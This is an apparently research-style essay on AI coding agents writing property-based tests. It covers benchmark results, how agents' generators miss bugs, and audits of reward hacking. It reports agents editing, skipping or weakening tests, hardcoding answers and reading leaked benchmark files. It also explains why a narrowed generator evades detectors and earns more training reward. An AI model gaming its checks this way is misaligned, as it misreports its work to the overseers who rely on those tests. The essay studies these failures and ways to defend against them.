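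One test checks a PostgreSQL function that returns the nth value in a range of rows, and it uses `assume()` to discard any query that the server rejects. Naziri and colleagues point out that this test can't detect a server that wrongly rejects a valid query. A Clang test has the same gap because it discards programs that fail to compile. Both tests treat an input as valid only if the program under test accepts it, so if a bug makes the program reject valid inputs, the test discards the inputs that would reveal the bug. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (2026) describes a testing pipeline that applies a similar rule to crashes. It treats any input that causes an unhandled crash as invalid and uses a language model to repair the input on the assumption that the program is correct. The paper acknowledges that this may exclude valid inputs, since it is difficult to decide whether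 the code or the input is at fault.

The PostgreSQL test also has a helpful restriction. It orders rows by values drawn from only five numbers and null, so rows often tie, and the failure it found involves tied rows. The small range of values made the important inputs more common, as it did with the quicksort.

The study's clearest case of narrowing involves a PyTorch function, `torch.fft.ifftshift`, which rearranges the elements of an array along chosen dimensions. The function failed when it was given an empty set of dimensions, and the agent reported this. But the strategy in the finished test leaves that case out. The agent correctly judged the failure to be a bug and still narrowed the generator, so the final test alone can't catch that bug. Naziri and colleagues don't say how often this happens. They recommend that evaluations examine an agent's reports as well as its final tests, and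 that agents record which inputs they exclude.

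## PBT-Bench: how often agents' generators miss a known bug

Neither study of Agentic-PBT could count the bugs its tests missed, because nobody knew where all the bugs were. Jing and colleagues avoided this problem in PBT-Bench, published in May 2026 and revised in October, by deliberately adding known bugs. The benchmark has 100 problems based on 40 real Python libraries, with 365 of these seeded bugs in total. An agent reads a library's documentation and writes tests, and its score is the share of the seeded bugs that those tests catch.

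### The bugs and the instructions

Each problem gives the agent a library with one or more seeded bugs, the library's documentation, and existing tests that all still pass. The agent can also read the source code, but that may not help much. According to PBT-Bench's web page, *Benchmarking AI Agents on Property-Based Bug Discovery*, every bug goes unnoticed in a ten-minute code review and sits at least two calls below the function a user would call. Off-by-one errors and other boundary mistakes are the most common kind, accounting for 65 of the 365 bugs.

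Every seeded bug breaks a rule in the documentation, so the inputs that trigger it are valid. The code has to handle these inputs, so tests should include them.

Jing and colleagues gave each bug a difficulty level before they tested any model. The last column shows the share of bugs caught, averaged over eight models and two prompts:

| Level | Bugs | What a test needs in order to trigger the bug | Share caught |
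|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | At most one condition on the input, such as a range or a size | 66% |
| 2 | 184 | Several conditions at the same time | 60% |
| 3 | 94 | A sequence of calls, or a comparison between calls | 51% |

Jing and colleagues write that default random inputs "almost never" trigger the bugs, which is too strong for some of them. The project page says that ordinary Hypothesis strategies are enough for some level 1 bugs. In bidict, a library for two-way dictionaries, another bug causes updating one non-empty dictionary from another to replace its contents instead of adding to them. About 70% of default inputs trigger this bug once a test makes that call. No model found it reliably because few of the agents' tests made the call, and a better generator wouldn't have helped the rest.

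The agents worked under two prompts. With the open-ended prompt, they had to write a test that fails because of a bug in the library. With the property-testing prompt, they had to write at least five Hypothesis tests based on the documentation, without hunting for any particular bug first. They had an hour for each problem.

### The budget of 200 inputs

Jing and colleagues give an outdated Hypothesis default of 200 inputs, and Naziri and colleagues also put the default at 100. The higher figure may come from an early version of the library, since Hypothesis' older documentation lists 200.

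The mistake shouldn't affect the results much, because the property-testing prompt tells agents to set the number of inputs to 200 in every test. It matters more to someone who applies the results to an ordinary project, where a test that keeps the default draws half as many inputs and will miss more of the bugs with rare triggers.

Even 200 inputs may be too few for some bugs. In one problem about finite fields, an agent's strategy drew the right kind of polynomial, but only some random seeds produced one that triggered the bug within the budget. Jing and colleagues propose raising the budget to 1,000 to separate such misses from those caused by a poor strategy, and the agent prompt in *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) already asks for 1,000. If one input in a thousand triggers a bug, the larger budget raises the chance of catching it from 18% to 63%.

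### How a test earns credit

The scoring program checks each seeded bug in turn:

1. It restores the library with all of the problem's bugs in place.
2. It runs each of the agent's test functions separately.
3. It removes one bug and leaves the others.
4. It runs each test function again.
5. It counts the bug as found if at least one function failed the first time and passed the second time.

For a problem with two seeded bugs, A and B, the possible results include these:

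| What the test does | All bugs present | Only bug A removed | Credit for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches bug A alone | Fails | Passes | Yes |
| Never generates an input that triggers A or B | Passes | Passes | No |
| Asserts something that is false even for correct code | Fails | Fails | No |
| Reliably catches both A and B | Fails | Fails | No |

The method needs no human judgement and gives no credit for false alarms. But the last row shows that it can undervalue a good generator. A test broad enough to catch both bugs gets no credit for either, while two narrower tests that each caught one would get full credit. The property-testing prompt reduces this problem by asking for one property per function, though two bugs can still break the same property.

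A test can also be credited by chance with finding a bug it can't catch. Suppose a test draws new inputs on each run, never catches bug A, and catches bug B half the time. A quarter of the time, it will fail on the first run and pass on the second, and the program will credit it with finding A.

### Recall by model and level

Recall is the share of seeded bugs that an agent's tests find. Under the property-testing prompt, recall ranged from 42.1% to 83.4% across the eight models in the original evaluation. Jing and colleagues later added Claude Opus 4.8, which reached 81.2%.

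| Model | Open-ended prompt | Property-testing prompt | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% | 93.1% | 83.2% | 74.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% | 87.0% | 79.3% | 67.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 66.6% | 72.1% | 75.9% | 74.5% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.2% | 62.8% | 70.9% | 67.8% | 53.9% |
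| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% | 70.5% | 61.8% | 49.6% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 37.8% | 58.1% | 65.9% | 59.4% | 52.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 54.3% | 69.3% | 56.2% | 41.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% | 52.5% | 43.7% | 29.8% |

The three level columns show results for the property-testing prompt. Each pools all bugs of its level, while the two overall columns weight each problem equally. Every model did worst on level 3, where a test has to combine several calls correctly as well as choose the right inputs.

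The recall figure for Opus 4.8 is uncertain because Jing and colleagues left out 23 of its 400 runs, which a fault in the testing setup had stopped early. If those runs counted as finding nothing, its recall would be 76.5%.

Opus 4.8's results also depended heavily on what it was asked to do. Under the open-ended prompt, it wrote about two test functions per problem, compared with 22 under the property-testing prompt. It found at least one bug in 97% of problems but all the bugs in only 12%. It probably stopped after one failing test because it was asked for "a test" that fails, although the prompt adds that there may be several issues. A shorter prompt with only the instruction to write Hypothesis tests from the documentation gave 81.0%, almost the same as the full property-testing prompt.

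Other sets of tests found most of the missed bugs. Under the property-testing prompt, Sonnet 4.6 reliably found 317 of the 365 bugs (86.8%), where "reliably" means in at least two of three runs. Including the bugs it reliably found under the open-ended prompt raises the total to 95.1%, and including the other seven models raises it to 99.5%. A reviewer who doubts a generator can therefore learn a lot from a second set of tests written by someone else, or even by the same model under a different prompt.

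### Filters and ranges that missed the bug

Jing and colleagues sampled failures to find out why the tests missed bugs. For each prompt, they took 20 failures from each of the original eight models, all from runs in which the agent had produced a test file. Of the 160 failures sampled under the property-testing prompt, they attribute 50 (31%) to an `assume()` filter that threw away the inputs that trigger the bug, and 49 (31%) to a strategy with the wrong range.

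| Model | Misused `assume()` | Wrong range | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 | 9 | 11 |

GLM 5.1 has the highest rate of filter misuse, at 75%, while Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B have none. Wrong ranges account for 20% to 50% of each model's failures, with Gemini 3 Flash the highest. These rates are rough because each model has only 20 failures. The 95% confidence interval is 51% to 91% for 15 out of 20, and 0% to 17% for 0 out of 20. GLM 5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash do seem to differ in filter misuse, but the difference between DeepSeek V3.2's ten cases and Sonnet 4.6's eight is too small to rank them.

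The percentages are shares of missed bugs, and most agents caught most of the bugs. Sonnet 4.6 missed about 17% of all the bugs, including nearly 5% because the agent never produced a test file. If filters caused 40% of the remaining misses, they made Sonnet miss about 5% of all the bugs.

One of Sonnet's filters came from a test of a sorted list. The bug affected lookups of values that were already in the list, and the test contained this line:

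```python
assume(query not in sl)
```

The agent may have added the filter for convenience. A value that isn't already in a sorted list has one correct position, while the position for a repeated value depends on whether the function should return the first place or the last. The filter lets the test avoid that question, but the bug was in how the function handled repeated values. The filter `assume(val1 != val2)`, mentioned earlier with the quicksort, also came from Sonnet.

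The ranges were wrong in two ways. For a bug that appears only with control characters, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a narrowed generator that allowed only letters, numbers, punctuation, symbols and separators. In another test, the same model used plain `st.integers()` for the time at which a cache entry expires. The bug appears only at particular boundary values, which this biased generator can produce but rarely does because its range is too wide.

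Plain default strategies of the second kind account for most of the failures of Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in this category. The two categories together therefore make up 62% of the failures, but not all of them involved narrowed generators. Using the most general strategy available protects against narrowing, but it would not have helped with the bugs that default strategies missed. A tester needs a general strategy and a second one that concentrates on the boundaries in the documentation.

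Some files labelled as misuse may contain a harmless filter and have missed the bug for another reason. A program assigned the labels by applying fixed rules to the text of the test file, the pattern of passes and failures, and the record of the agent's work. The rules detect features such as calls to `assume()` and default strategies, but Jing and colleagues describe no step that measures which inputs a filter removed. An early version of the rules counted files that only imported `assume`. A filter is harmful if the test catches the bug once the filter is removed, so rerunning each test without its filter would show which filters were harmful.

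The labels also conflict with one of the paper's explanations. Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 did worse under the property-testing prompt than under the open-ended one, and Jing and colleagues suggest that the property-testing template led these models to exclude the inputs that trigger the bugs. That could be true of DeepSeek, since filters or ranges caused 14 of its 20 failures. But they caused only five of Grok's, the fewest for any of the eight models, and Grok's most common failure was an assertion with wrong expected results.

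Under the open-ended prompt, 59% of the sampled failures came from wrong expected results and 32% from using a few fixed inputs that missed the bug. None involved filters or ranges, since no agent used Hypothesis. Asking for property tests removed most of these mistakes but introduced new ones in the choice of inputs.

Jing and colleagues suggest warning agents not to use `assume()` to skip inputs that look suspicious. They expect this to recover many of the missed bugs but haven't tested it. The warning conflicts with Agentic-PBT's instruction to leave out doubtful inputs, so it would probably also cause more false alarms. Rerunning the agent may help too. The researchers repeated 28 of the sampled runs for an unrelated reason, and the new tests caught 11 of the 28 bugs.

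### What the failures imply about intent

The filters that hid bugs were most likely honest mistakes, because the agents had no reason to do this deliberately. They hadn't written the code, the prompt calls a test that fails immediately "excellent", and every such filter lowered their score.

A filter is therefore weak evidence of bad intent. Suppose that one agent in a hundred tries to hide a bug and always does so with a filter, while honest agents filter out a bug's triggers 5% of the time, roughly Sonnet's rate here. The chance that such a filter was deliberate is then about 17%. A reviewer should reject the test in either case, because it doesn't check the inputs it excludes.

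The labels don't show whether an agent included its filter in the first draft or added it after mistaking a real failure for a false alarm, as can happen in Agentic-PBT's loop. The second case is more worrying because the agent had already found the bug. Jing and colleagues released the records of the agents' work, so someone could count how often this happened.

PBT-Bench also reports running Sonnet 4.6 on 30 problems with a prompt that explicitly invited it to cheat, and finding no sign of an attack, such as a test that checks which version of the library it is running on. This is reassuring about the benchmark's scores, but it doesn't help much in judging whether agents hide bugs. Cheating in this experiment meant earning credit for bugs that the tests hadn't really caught, whereas an agent hiding bugs in its own code would want its tests to miss them. The inspection also wasn't aimed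 at filters such as `assume(query not in sl)`. Even for the attacks it did cover, finding none in 30 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%, and only one model was tested.

During early runs, a fault in the setup sometimes left backup files from the bug-seeding step where agents could read them. Agents did so, unprompted, in 383 of the 4,800 runs (8%). A program identified these cases by searching for commands that read the files, so some may have been accidental. The researchers repeated the affected runs and found no significant effect on recall.

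At least two differences from PBT-Bench suggest that agents would narrow their generators more often when testing their own code. A passing test may complete the agent's task, so a narrowed generator helps the agent, whereas in PBT-Bench it hurts the agent's result. The agent may also have the same blind spots when writing the generator as when writing the code, whereas the faults in PBT-Bench came from somebody else.

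But PBT-Bench's bugs are also harder to catch than ordinary ones. Jing and colleagues designed them to escape the existing tests and dropped any problem that both of their reference models solved completely. An agent's own mistakes may include many that any generator would expose. We therefore can't use the benchmark to estimate how often agents miss bugs when they test their own code, or even to set a lower limit. It does show that capable models often exclude the inputs that trigger a bug, even when they have every reason to include them, so a reviewer can't rely on an agent's good intentions alone.

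### Seeded bugs as an acceptance check

The same method can test a generator before a project accepts it:

1. Start with a version of the code that passes the property test.
2. Add one seeded bug whose triggering inputs are valid.
3. Run the test several times with different random seeds. It should fail.
4. Remove the bug and repeat with the next one.
5. Accept the generator only if the test catches every bug in a required share of the runs.

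Because the code contains only one seeded bug at a time, a broad test doesn't lose credit for catching several.

In *Etna*, Keles, Shi and colleagues (2026) compare generators this way across five programming languages. They prefer seeded bugs to code coverage because tests with higher coverage don't always find more bugs. They write the bugs by hand so they can make sure each one breaks some part of the property. One bug makes a search tree's insert function go wrong when the key is already in the tree, so a generator that rarely repeats a key would rarely catch it.

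Keles and colleagues run each generator ten times on each bug, for up to 60 seconds each time, and count the bug as solved only if all ten runs find it. The quicksort generator that draws ten values from 10,000 catches the lost duplicates in 36% of runs, so it would pass a single-run check more than a third of the time, but would pass ten runs in a row only about once in 25,000 attempts. A generator that does pass all ten has, with 95% confidence, at least a 74% chance of catching that bug in any one run.

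If the test misses a seeded bug, the property may be at fault rather than the generator. To find out, a reviewer can run the correct and faulty versions on the same generated inputs and compare the results. If the results never differ, the generator isn't reaching the bug. If they differ and the test still passes, the property is too weak. When the property detects every difference, the share of inputs on which the results differ also directly estimates p.

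### What the check costs

Ten runs for each of 20 seeded bugs make 200 runs, which take a little over three minutes if each run takes one second. With the 60-second limit that Keles and colleagues use, they could take up to three hours and 20 minutes. A run ends as soon as it finds the bug, so the slowest runs are those in which the generator misses it.

Measuring coverage takes much less computation than testing against seeded faults. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) points out that coverage adds very little overhead and needs only one version of the program, while seeded faults need many versions and one run isn't enough for statistical confidence. In compiled languages, each version also needs a new build. Running time also grows with the number of tests. In one PBT-Bench run, GLM 5.1 wrote 96 test functions for a single problem, the scoring program reached its 30-minute limit, and all four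 of the problem's bugs counted as missed.

Choosing the bugs takes more human work than running them. Jing and colleagues used language models to propose bugs but reviewed every one, and they say this review, rather than computing power, limits the benchmark's size. A project doesn't need hundreds of bugs, but someone has to confirm that each one breaks a documented rule on valid inputs.

The bugs must also stay hidden from the agent that writes the generator. An agent that knew the bugs could target the inputs that trigger them and neglect the rest. The 383 runs with leaked backup files suggest that some agents will read such material if they find it.

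### Bugs that nobody thought to seed

Passing the check shows only that a test can catch the seeded bugs. The quicksort generator that draws ten values from 0 to 99 would pass every time if the seeded bug dropped duplicates, even though there are valid lists it never draws. If the same agent chose the seeded bugs and wrote the generator, it could overlook the same inputs in both.

Bugs from a project's history are useful because they show where its programmers have gone wrong. Jing and colleagues found real counterparts for five of their seeded bugs. One of these seeded bugs, in the tomlkit library, undoes part of the fix for a problem that users had reported, so the example from the original report fails again. But old bugs can't represent kinds of mistakes that nobody has made or noticed yet.

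While looking for real counterparts to PBT-Bench's seeded bugs, Jing and colleagues found that two of the libraries already had unseeded bugs that contradicted their documentation. In bidict, an operation that should either succeed completely or change nothing could stop halfway. In transitions, a library for state machines, a function could run before all the conditions for it were met. A test that catches one of these defects but no seeded bug fails both before and after the scoring program removes the seeded bug, so it earns no credit and looks the same as a test with a wrong assertion.

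The same mistake could occur in the first step of an acceptance check, where the test must pass on the original code. If the test fails there, someone should investigate before changing the generator, because the failure may come from a real bug that the project's other tests missed.

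## Agents that write the code and may also change its tests

The agents in PBT-Bench tested code that someone else had broken, and they gained nothing by missing a bug. Many coding agents work under different conditions. Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, turns a user's request into a written specification, then writes the code, the properties and the generators from that specification. When a test fails, Kiro also helps decide whether to change the code or the test.

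### A storage test that failed on its 75th input

In *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found*, published on Kiro's own site, Dakwala describes how Kiro built part of a chat application. The application stores API keys, the passwords programs use to call services such as OpenAI's, under the name of each provider. Kiro derived a round-trip property from the specification: saving any key under any provider name and then loading it should return the same key. It tested the property on 100 inputs with fast-check, a property-testing library for TypeScript. The 75th input failed, and the library shrank it to the provider name `__proto__` and a key consisting of one space.

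That name has a special meaning in JavaScript. Almost every object has a prototype, a parent object from which it inherits whatever it lacks itself, and `__proto__` is the name through which a program reads or replaces the prototype. It can't serve as an ordinary label:

```javascript
const apiKeys = {};
apiKeys["__proto__"] = "secret";  // JavaScript ignores this
apiKeys["__proto__"];             // gives the prototype, not "secret"
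```

The application therefore lost the key and returned an empty object instead. Kiro fixed the saving function by creating the object without a prototype, which makes `__proto__` an ordinary label, and also made the loading function safer. Despite the title of the post, Dakwala says an attacker could not have exploited the bug, though later changes to the code might have made that possible.

If Kiro had built provider names from letters and digits only, the test could never have found the fault, because `__proto__` contains underscores. A reviewer would probably have accepted the restriction, since "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" both fit it. JavaScript objects also inherit some names made only of letters, such as `constructor`, but these would not have exposed the fault, because a program can store its own value under them and read it back.

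Even a generator that drew nine-character strings uniformly from all 95 printable ASCII characters would produce `__proto__` only about once in 6 × 10¹⁷ attempts. The test found the bug because fast-check's string generator deliberately includes `__proto__` as a known source of bugs. Dakwala argues that the knowledge of past bugs built into a library can make up for the blind spots of a model that writes both code and tests. That seems right, but only as long as the model doesn't replace or narrow the library's general generator.

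The budget of 100 trials may also have been barely enough. If one input in 75 triggers the fault, a run of 100 misses it 26% of the time. A single failure at trial 75 is compatible with a true rate from about one in 20 to one in 3,000, and at the lowest of these rates most runs would have passed.

### Three ways to make the test pass

According to Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests*, a page of product documentation updated in August 2026, the tool can respond to a counterexample by updating the code automatically, or it can offer the user a choice of changing the specification, the code or the test. All three would have ended the failure on `__proto__`:

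| What changes | The change in this example | When it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Store keys in an object without a prototype | The specification allows any string as a provider name |
| Specification | Allow only letters and digits in provider names | The application's owner wants that rule, and the code rejects other names |
| Test | Generate only letters and digits | The specification already excludes other names |

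The requirement was for arbitrary strings, so only the first change is correct. An agent that asks whether an input is realistic could easily dismiss `__proto__`, as Agentic-PBT's triage might, because nobody is likely to give a service that name.

In the product announcement *Kiro is generally available*, Swaminathan and Ilinca write that AI models "often 'game' the solution by modifying tests instead of fixing code". They give no figures. They present property-based testing as the answer, but a model can modify property tests too. Kiro's documentation lists weak and wrong properties among the limits of the method but doesn't mention generators that leave out valid inputs. It also doesn't report how often Kiro or its users resolve a failure by changing the test. Property tests are optional by default, so some projects built with Kiro may never run any.

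### What audits count as weakening a test

Several 2026 studies do have figures, but they count different things. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, audited a small coding model that they had trained at Microsoft Research. The model had to fix real bugs in Python projects, and the researchers looked for reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without solving the problem. Simple rules first picked out suspicious runs, and language models then judged them against a list of numbered categories. Four of these concern tests directly:

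- weakening a test used for grading, by deleting or relaxing an assertion
- weakening an existing test that the grading program leaves in place
- marking an existing test as skipped or as expected to fail
- presenting a new test as validation when its assertion can't fail or has no connection to the code

The last category, the vacuous test, is reported but can't by itself lead to a verdict of reward hacking. The paper gives inconsistent rates of confirmed attempts, with 2.5% in the main text, 3.07% in a caption, and 1.2% (31 of 2,499 runs) in the appendix. Kim and colleagues say no attempt affected a score, yet they label their worked example a "confirmed effective" case.

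Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, created a direct conflict between the task and its tests. Eight models worked on nine programming problems whose checkers were defective, for example because they rejected valid solutions. Any change to the test files counted as reward hacking, even if the submitted solution was correct, and so did writing expected answers into the code. Each condition had 360 runs:

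| Condition | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| No policy and no reporting tool | 23.6% |
| A tool for reporting defects | 15.0% |
| A written policy against both kinds of hacking | 9.7% |
| Policy and reporting tool | 5.3% |

In the first condition, 50 of the 85 hacks hardcoded answers and 35 changed test files. With both interventions, 19 hacks remained, 15 of which changed test files. These figures don't describe models in general, because Gomez dropped six other models after a first screening for hacking too rarely. On nine comparison problems with sound checkers, there was almost no hacking.

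*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2026) reviews how one of the team's own models behaved on software tasks used for training. It defines test-oracle tampering as changing whatever decides correctness, including assertions, expected outputs, fixtures (a test's prepared data) and skip markers. Harness tampering means changing the machinery around the tests, such as time limits and the selection of tests to run. A separate category, overfitting to visible tests, appeared in 30% of runs and involves fitting the code to the tests without changing them. Runs with test-oracle tampering solved 47% of their tasks, compared with 60% overall. Tampering may not have worked in that environment, or the model may have tampered mostly on tasks it couldn't solve.

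*TensorBench* (2026) comes closest to the case of an agent checking its own work. It gave seven agents 199 tasks each, nearly all new compiler features, and the agents wrote tests for their own features. Two language models then examined all 1,393 runs for weakened existing tests, vacuous new tests, new tests that never called the requested feature, and patches with no real content. They flagged vacuous tests in 25.5% of the runs by Qwen3 and 17.9% of those by Gemini 3.1, the two agents with the worst records.

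| Audit | What the rate covers | Rate | How a narrowed generator would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | All confirmed attempts at reward hacking | 1.2% to 3.1% | Perhaps as weakening an existing test |
| Gomez, no intervention | Changes to test files | 9.7% | As a changed test file, like any other edit |
| *The Verification Horizon* | Test-oracle tampering | 3.7% | Perhaps as a changed test |
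| *The Verification Horizon* | Harness tampering | 8.3% | Probably not at all |
| *TensorBench*, five agents | Overall adversarial verdicts | 1.5% or less each | Perhaps as weakening an existing test |
| *TensorBench*, Gemini 3.1 and Qwen3 | Overall adversarial verdicts | 5.4% and 17.0% | Perhaps as weakening an existing test |

None of these audits counts narrowed generators separately. The claim that coding agents deliberately narrow generators to hide bugs is therefore an inference from related behaviour, and these tables don't show how often it happens.

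### Why a changed range is hard to detect

Many detectors look at assertions, so they can miss a narrowed generator. If an agent replaced the general string generator in Kiro's storage test with one that produces only letters and digits, the assertion and expected output would stay the same, the test would still run on 100 inputs, and there would be no skip marker. The test wouldn't be vacuous either, since it would still fail if the application saved nothing. Kim and colleagues list accepting "a strictly larger set of outputs" among the clearest signs of weakening. Narrowing a generator doesn't produce that sign, because the test accepts the same outputs for each input as before but draws its inputs from a smaller set.

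*All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) classifies agents' tests by searching for patterns in their assertions, and it acknowledges part of this problem. A test in its strongest category contains an equality check, but that check may be the wrong one, and the test's inputs may never be able to make it fail.

Ordinary unit tests can also pass weak code when their inputs are too narrow. *SWE Atlas* (2026) replaced the body of an email-processing function with a single line returning zero, then ran a test written by GPT-5.4. All three assertions still passed, because every message in the test's mailbox had already been seen and zero was the correct answer. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) describes a test meant to check a stricter rule about upper and lower case, but the test's only input gives the same result under the old rule and the new one.

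Counting unusual inputs is a better idea, but it is hard to apply to property tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compares tests written by agents and by humans, and searches the files for boundary values such as zero, negative numbers and empty collections. That search would count the zero in `st.integers(0, 99)` but find nothing in `st.integers()`, even though the latter generates zero, negative numbers and many other values. A useful count has to come from the inputs the generator produces.

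Flagging every edit to a test file would catch a changed input range, but it would also flag every legitimate repair. To separate many of these cases, the project could keep the old generator and run it on the agent's final code. The edit may have hidden any input that still breaks the property, and a reviewer can check the specification to see whether that input is valid. This doesn't help if the agent's first draft already had a narrow generator, because there is no older version to run.

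### The evidence on intent

The main reason to suspect that agents would narrow generators is how they have behaved when they had to pass other tests. In Gomez's first condition, agents changed the test files in about one run in ten. *Building to the Test* (2026) studied agents that had access to the tests for a library they were supposed to write. The agents put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration and left the library unused or missing. Narrowing a generator would take no more skill than this, because the failing test comes with a shrunk counterexample that shows the agent which input to exclude.

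A good deal of evidence also points to innocent explanations. PBT-Bench's agents often excluded the inputs that trigger a bug, even though doing so could only lower their scores. *SWE Atlas* found that agents mostly test the normal case and rarely check what a function should leave unchanged, which looks more like a lack of imagination than concealment. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a model wrote tests to review a patch by another agent. The model could see the patch, so it could have favoured it by testing only what the patch got right. In 32 runs, the researchers found no test that passed on the agent's patch and failed on the reference solution. Poor tests were a more common problem, with some too strict and others too lenient. This is only mild reassurance about self-testing, since the model was reviewing another agent's work.

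Gomez's results don't establish intent either. Hacking fell by 78% when the models had both a rule and a way to report the defect, so most of it was avoidable. But the checkers were broken, and some of the agents that edited them may have believed they were repairing them. The definition deliberately covers such edits regardless of intent.

Stronger evidence would need a record of a run showing that the test failed, that the agent recognized the failing input as valid, and that it then excluded the input without telling anyone. The last condition matters because an agent can exclude inputs without concealing a bug. Agentic-PBT's final test for PyTorch's `ifftshift` left out the inputs that trigger a real bug, but the agent had reported that bug.

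An experiment could test for this directly by giving agents faulty code that is hard to fix, a generator they can edit, and a specification that explicitly allows the failing input. Excluding that input would then be wrong, so researchers could count how often agents exclude it and how often they disclose the change, and test whether a reporting tool alters either number.

### Separating the coder from the tester

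A project can protect its generators without knowing whether an agent meant to weaken them. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose that the agent that writes the code, the builder, should never supply the only evidence that the code works. A second agent, the verifier, starts without the builder's conversation and writes tests from the specification before it sees any code. The verifier doesn't repair anything, and the builder sees the counterexamples but not the tests, so it can't tailor its code to the tests.

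Their study used three small web services with 46 seeded faults, and ran everything five times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the builder and, in a fresh context, also the verifier:

| Who wrote the tests | What they worked from | Faults caught | Correct programs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Specification and its own code | 85.1% | 0 of 15 |
| Verifier | Specification only | 90.6% | 6 of 15 |
| Verifier | Specification and code together | 93.7% | 6 of 15 |
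| Verifier | Specification first, then code | 95.4% | 8 of 15 |
| Verifier from another provider (GPT-5.5) | Specification first, then code | 85.1% | 0 of 15 |

The faults that the builder missed seem much like those a narrow generator would miss. In the payment service, each request carries a key so that a retry doesn't charge the customer twice. The specification ties that key to the user, and the builder's code did this correctly. But its tests never tried a retry by the same user from a new login session, so they missed a seeded fault that tied the key to the session. A similar fault affected the markers that keep a user's place in a long list. The builder's tests caught these two faults in none of ten attempts, while the verifier that worked in both stages caught them in six.

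The verifier's advantage may not come entirely from its independence. It used between 67,000 and 126,000 extra tokens per run, and it was shown up to six faulty versions of the program that its tests had failed to catch and could then add more tests. A builder with the same budget and hints might have closed part of the gap. The main comparison also depends on 12 of the 46 faults, 11 of which favoured the verifier, and one of the three services showed no difference. Every program the builder delivered was correct, so the study can't show how well separating the two roles works against an agent that is hiding something.

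The result for GPT-5.5 counts against the idea that the verifier must come from a different company. But Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may just have been the weaker tester on these services.

Basing the tests on the specification addresses a different weakness. *Spec-Driven PBT* points out that when an agent derives properties from code, they assert what the code already does or is described as doing. Generators can have the same problem. An agent that reads a function limited to short lists may copy that limit into its generator, even though the specification allows longer lists. Kiro also works from a specification, but it interprets that specification for both the code and the tests, so a misreading can end up in both.

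The tester should be able to read the code, preferably after it has finalized a first set of tests, but the coding agent shouldn't be able to change the generator. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, tests did worse when they were written without seeing the patch, and Sion and April's verifier caught slightly more faults with the code than with the specification alone. Kim and colleagues' audit illustrates the value of restricting edits. Most of the attempts it confirmed were edits to graded tests, and these achieved nothing because the grading program discarded the edited files and restored its own.

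### When the coding agent is right about the generator

Generators contain mistakes too, and the coding agent is often the first to notice them. A generator may draw inputs that the specification rules out, or the specification may have changed since the generator was written. An agent that can't correct the generator must leave a false alarm in place or, worse, change correct code to satisfy it. Kim and colleagues accept that agents often have good reason to update tests alongside the code, and they consider about five of the cases they judged to be weakened tests close to honest mistakes.

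Sion and April's test runner called every test function without arguments, so tests that needed arguments failed on every program, including the correct reference version. This accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that they had counted as invalid. Before they corrected for it, the most thorough verifier would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs. In one run, the builder recognized that the failures came from the way the tests were called, said so, and left its code unchanged. It could do this because the rules allowed it to reject a counterexample that contradicts the specification.

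Under that rule, the coding agent may object to a test but may not edit it. An objection to a generator could consist of the failing input, the sentence in the specification that excludes it, and the proposed change. The old generator stays in use until a person or a separate agent decides. If an agent objected to `__proto__` because no provider has that name, a reviewer would find that the requirement covers any string. The reviewer would then either reject the objection or change the requirement and have the code refuse such names.

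Results from Gomez's reporting tool suggest that agents can use such a channel well. They identified the defect correctly in 99.4% of the reports they filed, and having both the tool and the policy made no measurable difference to cost or to the share of problems solved. But Gomez gave them the tool only on the problems with defective checkers, so there was always a defect to report. In an ordinary project, most generators are probably sound and the failing input is often a real bug, so reviewers should expect a larger share of mistaken objections.

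## Training rewards that depend on model-written generators

Reinforcement learning trains a model on code by letting it attempt many tasks, giving each attempt a numerical reward, and making attempts like the successful ones more likely. The reward usually comes from running the program on tests. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) recommend this as the main signal wherever the code can run, in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*.

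When the tests come with the task, a model can raise its reward only by writing programs that pass them, but a model that also writes the generator for those tests can also raise its reward by changing the inputs. Training can reinforce this behavior even without any intent to hide bugs.

### How a narrower generator earns more reward

Suppose a model writes a program and the generator for its property test, and earns a reward of 1 if all n tests pass and 0 otherwise. Let c be the probability that the program is correct and p, as before, the chance that a generated input exposes the bug in a wrong one. Since a wrong program passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n, the chance of a reward is

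c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n

Better code raises c and a weaker generator lowers p, and either change increases the result. With 100 tests:

| What the model does | c | p | Chance of a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 2% | 65% |
| Writes better code | 70% | 2% | 74% |
| Biases the generator | 60% | 0.5% | 84% |
| Narrows the generator | 60% | 0 | 100% |

To reach 84% with the original generator, the model would have to write correct programs 82% of the time. Adding one argument, such as `max_size=50`, may be enough to narrow the generator.

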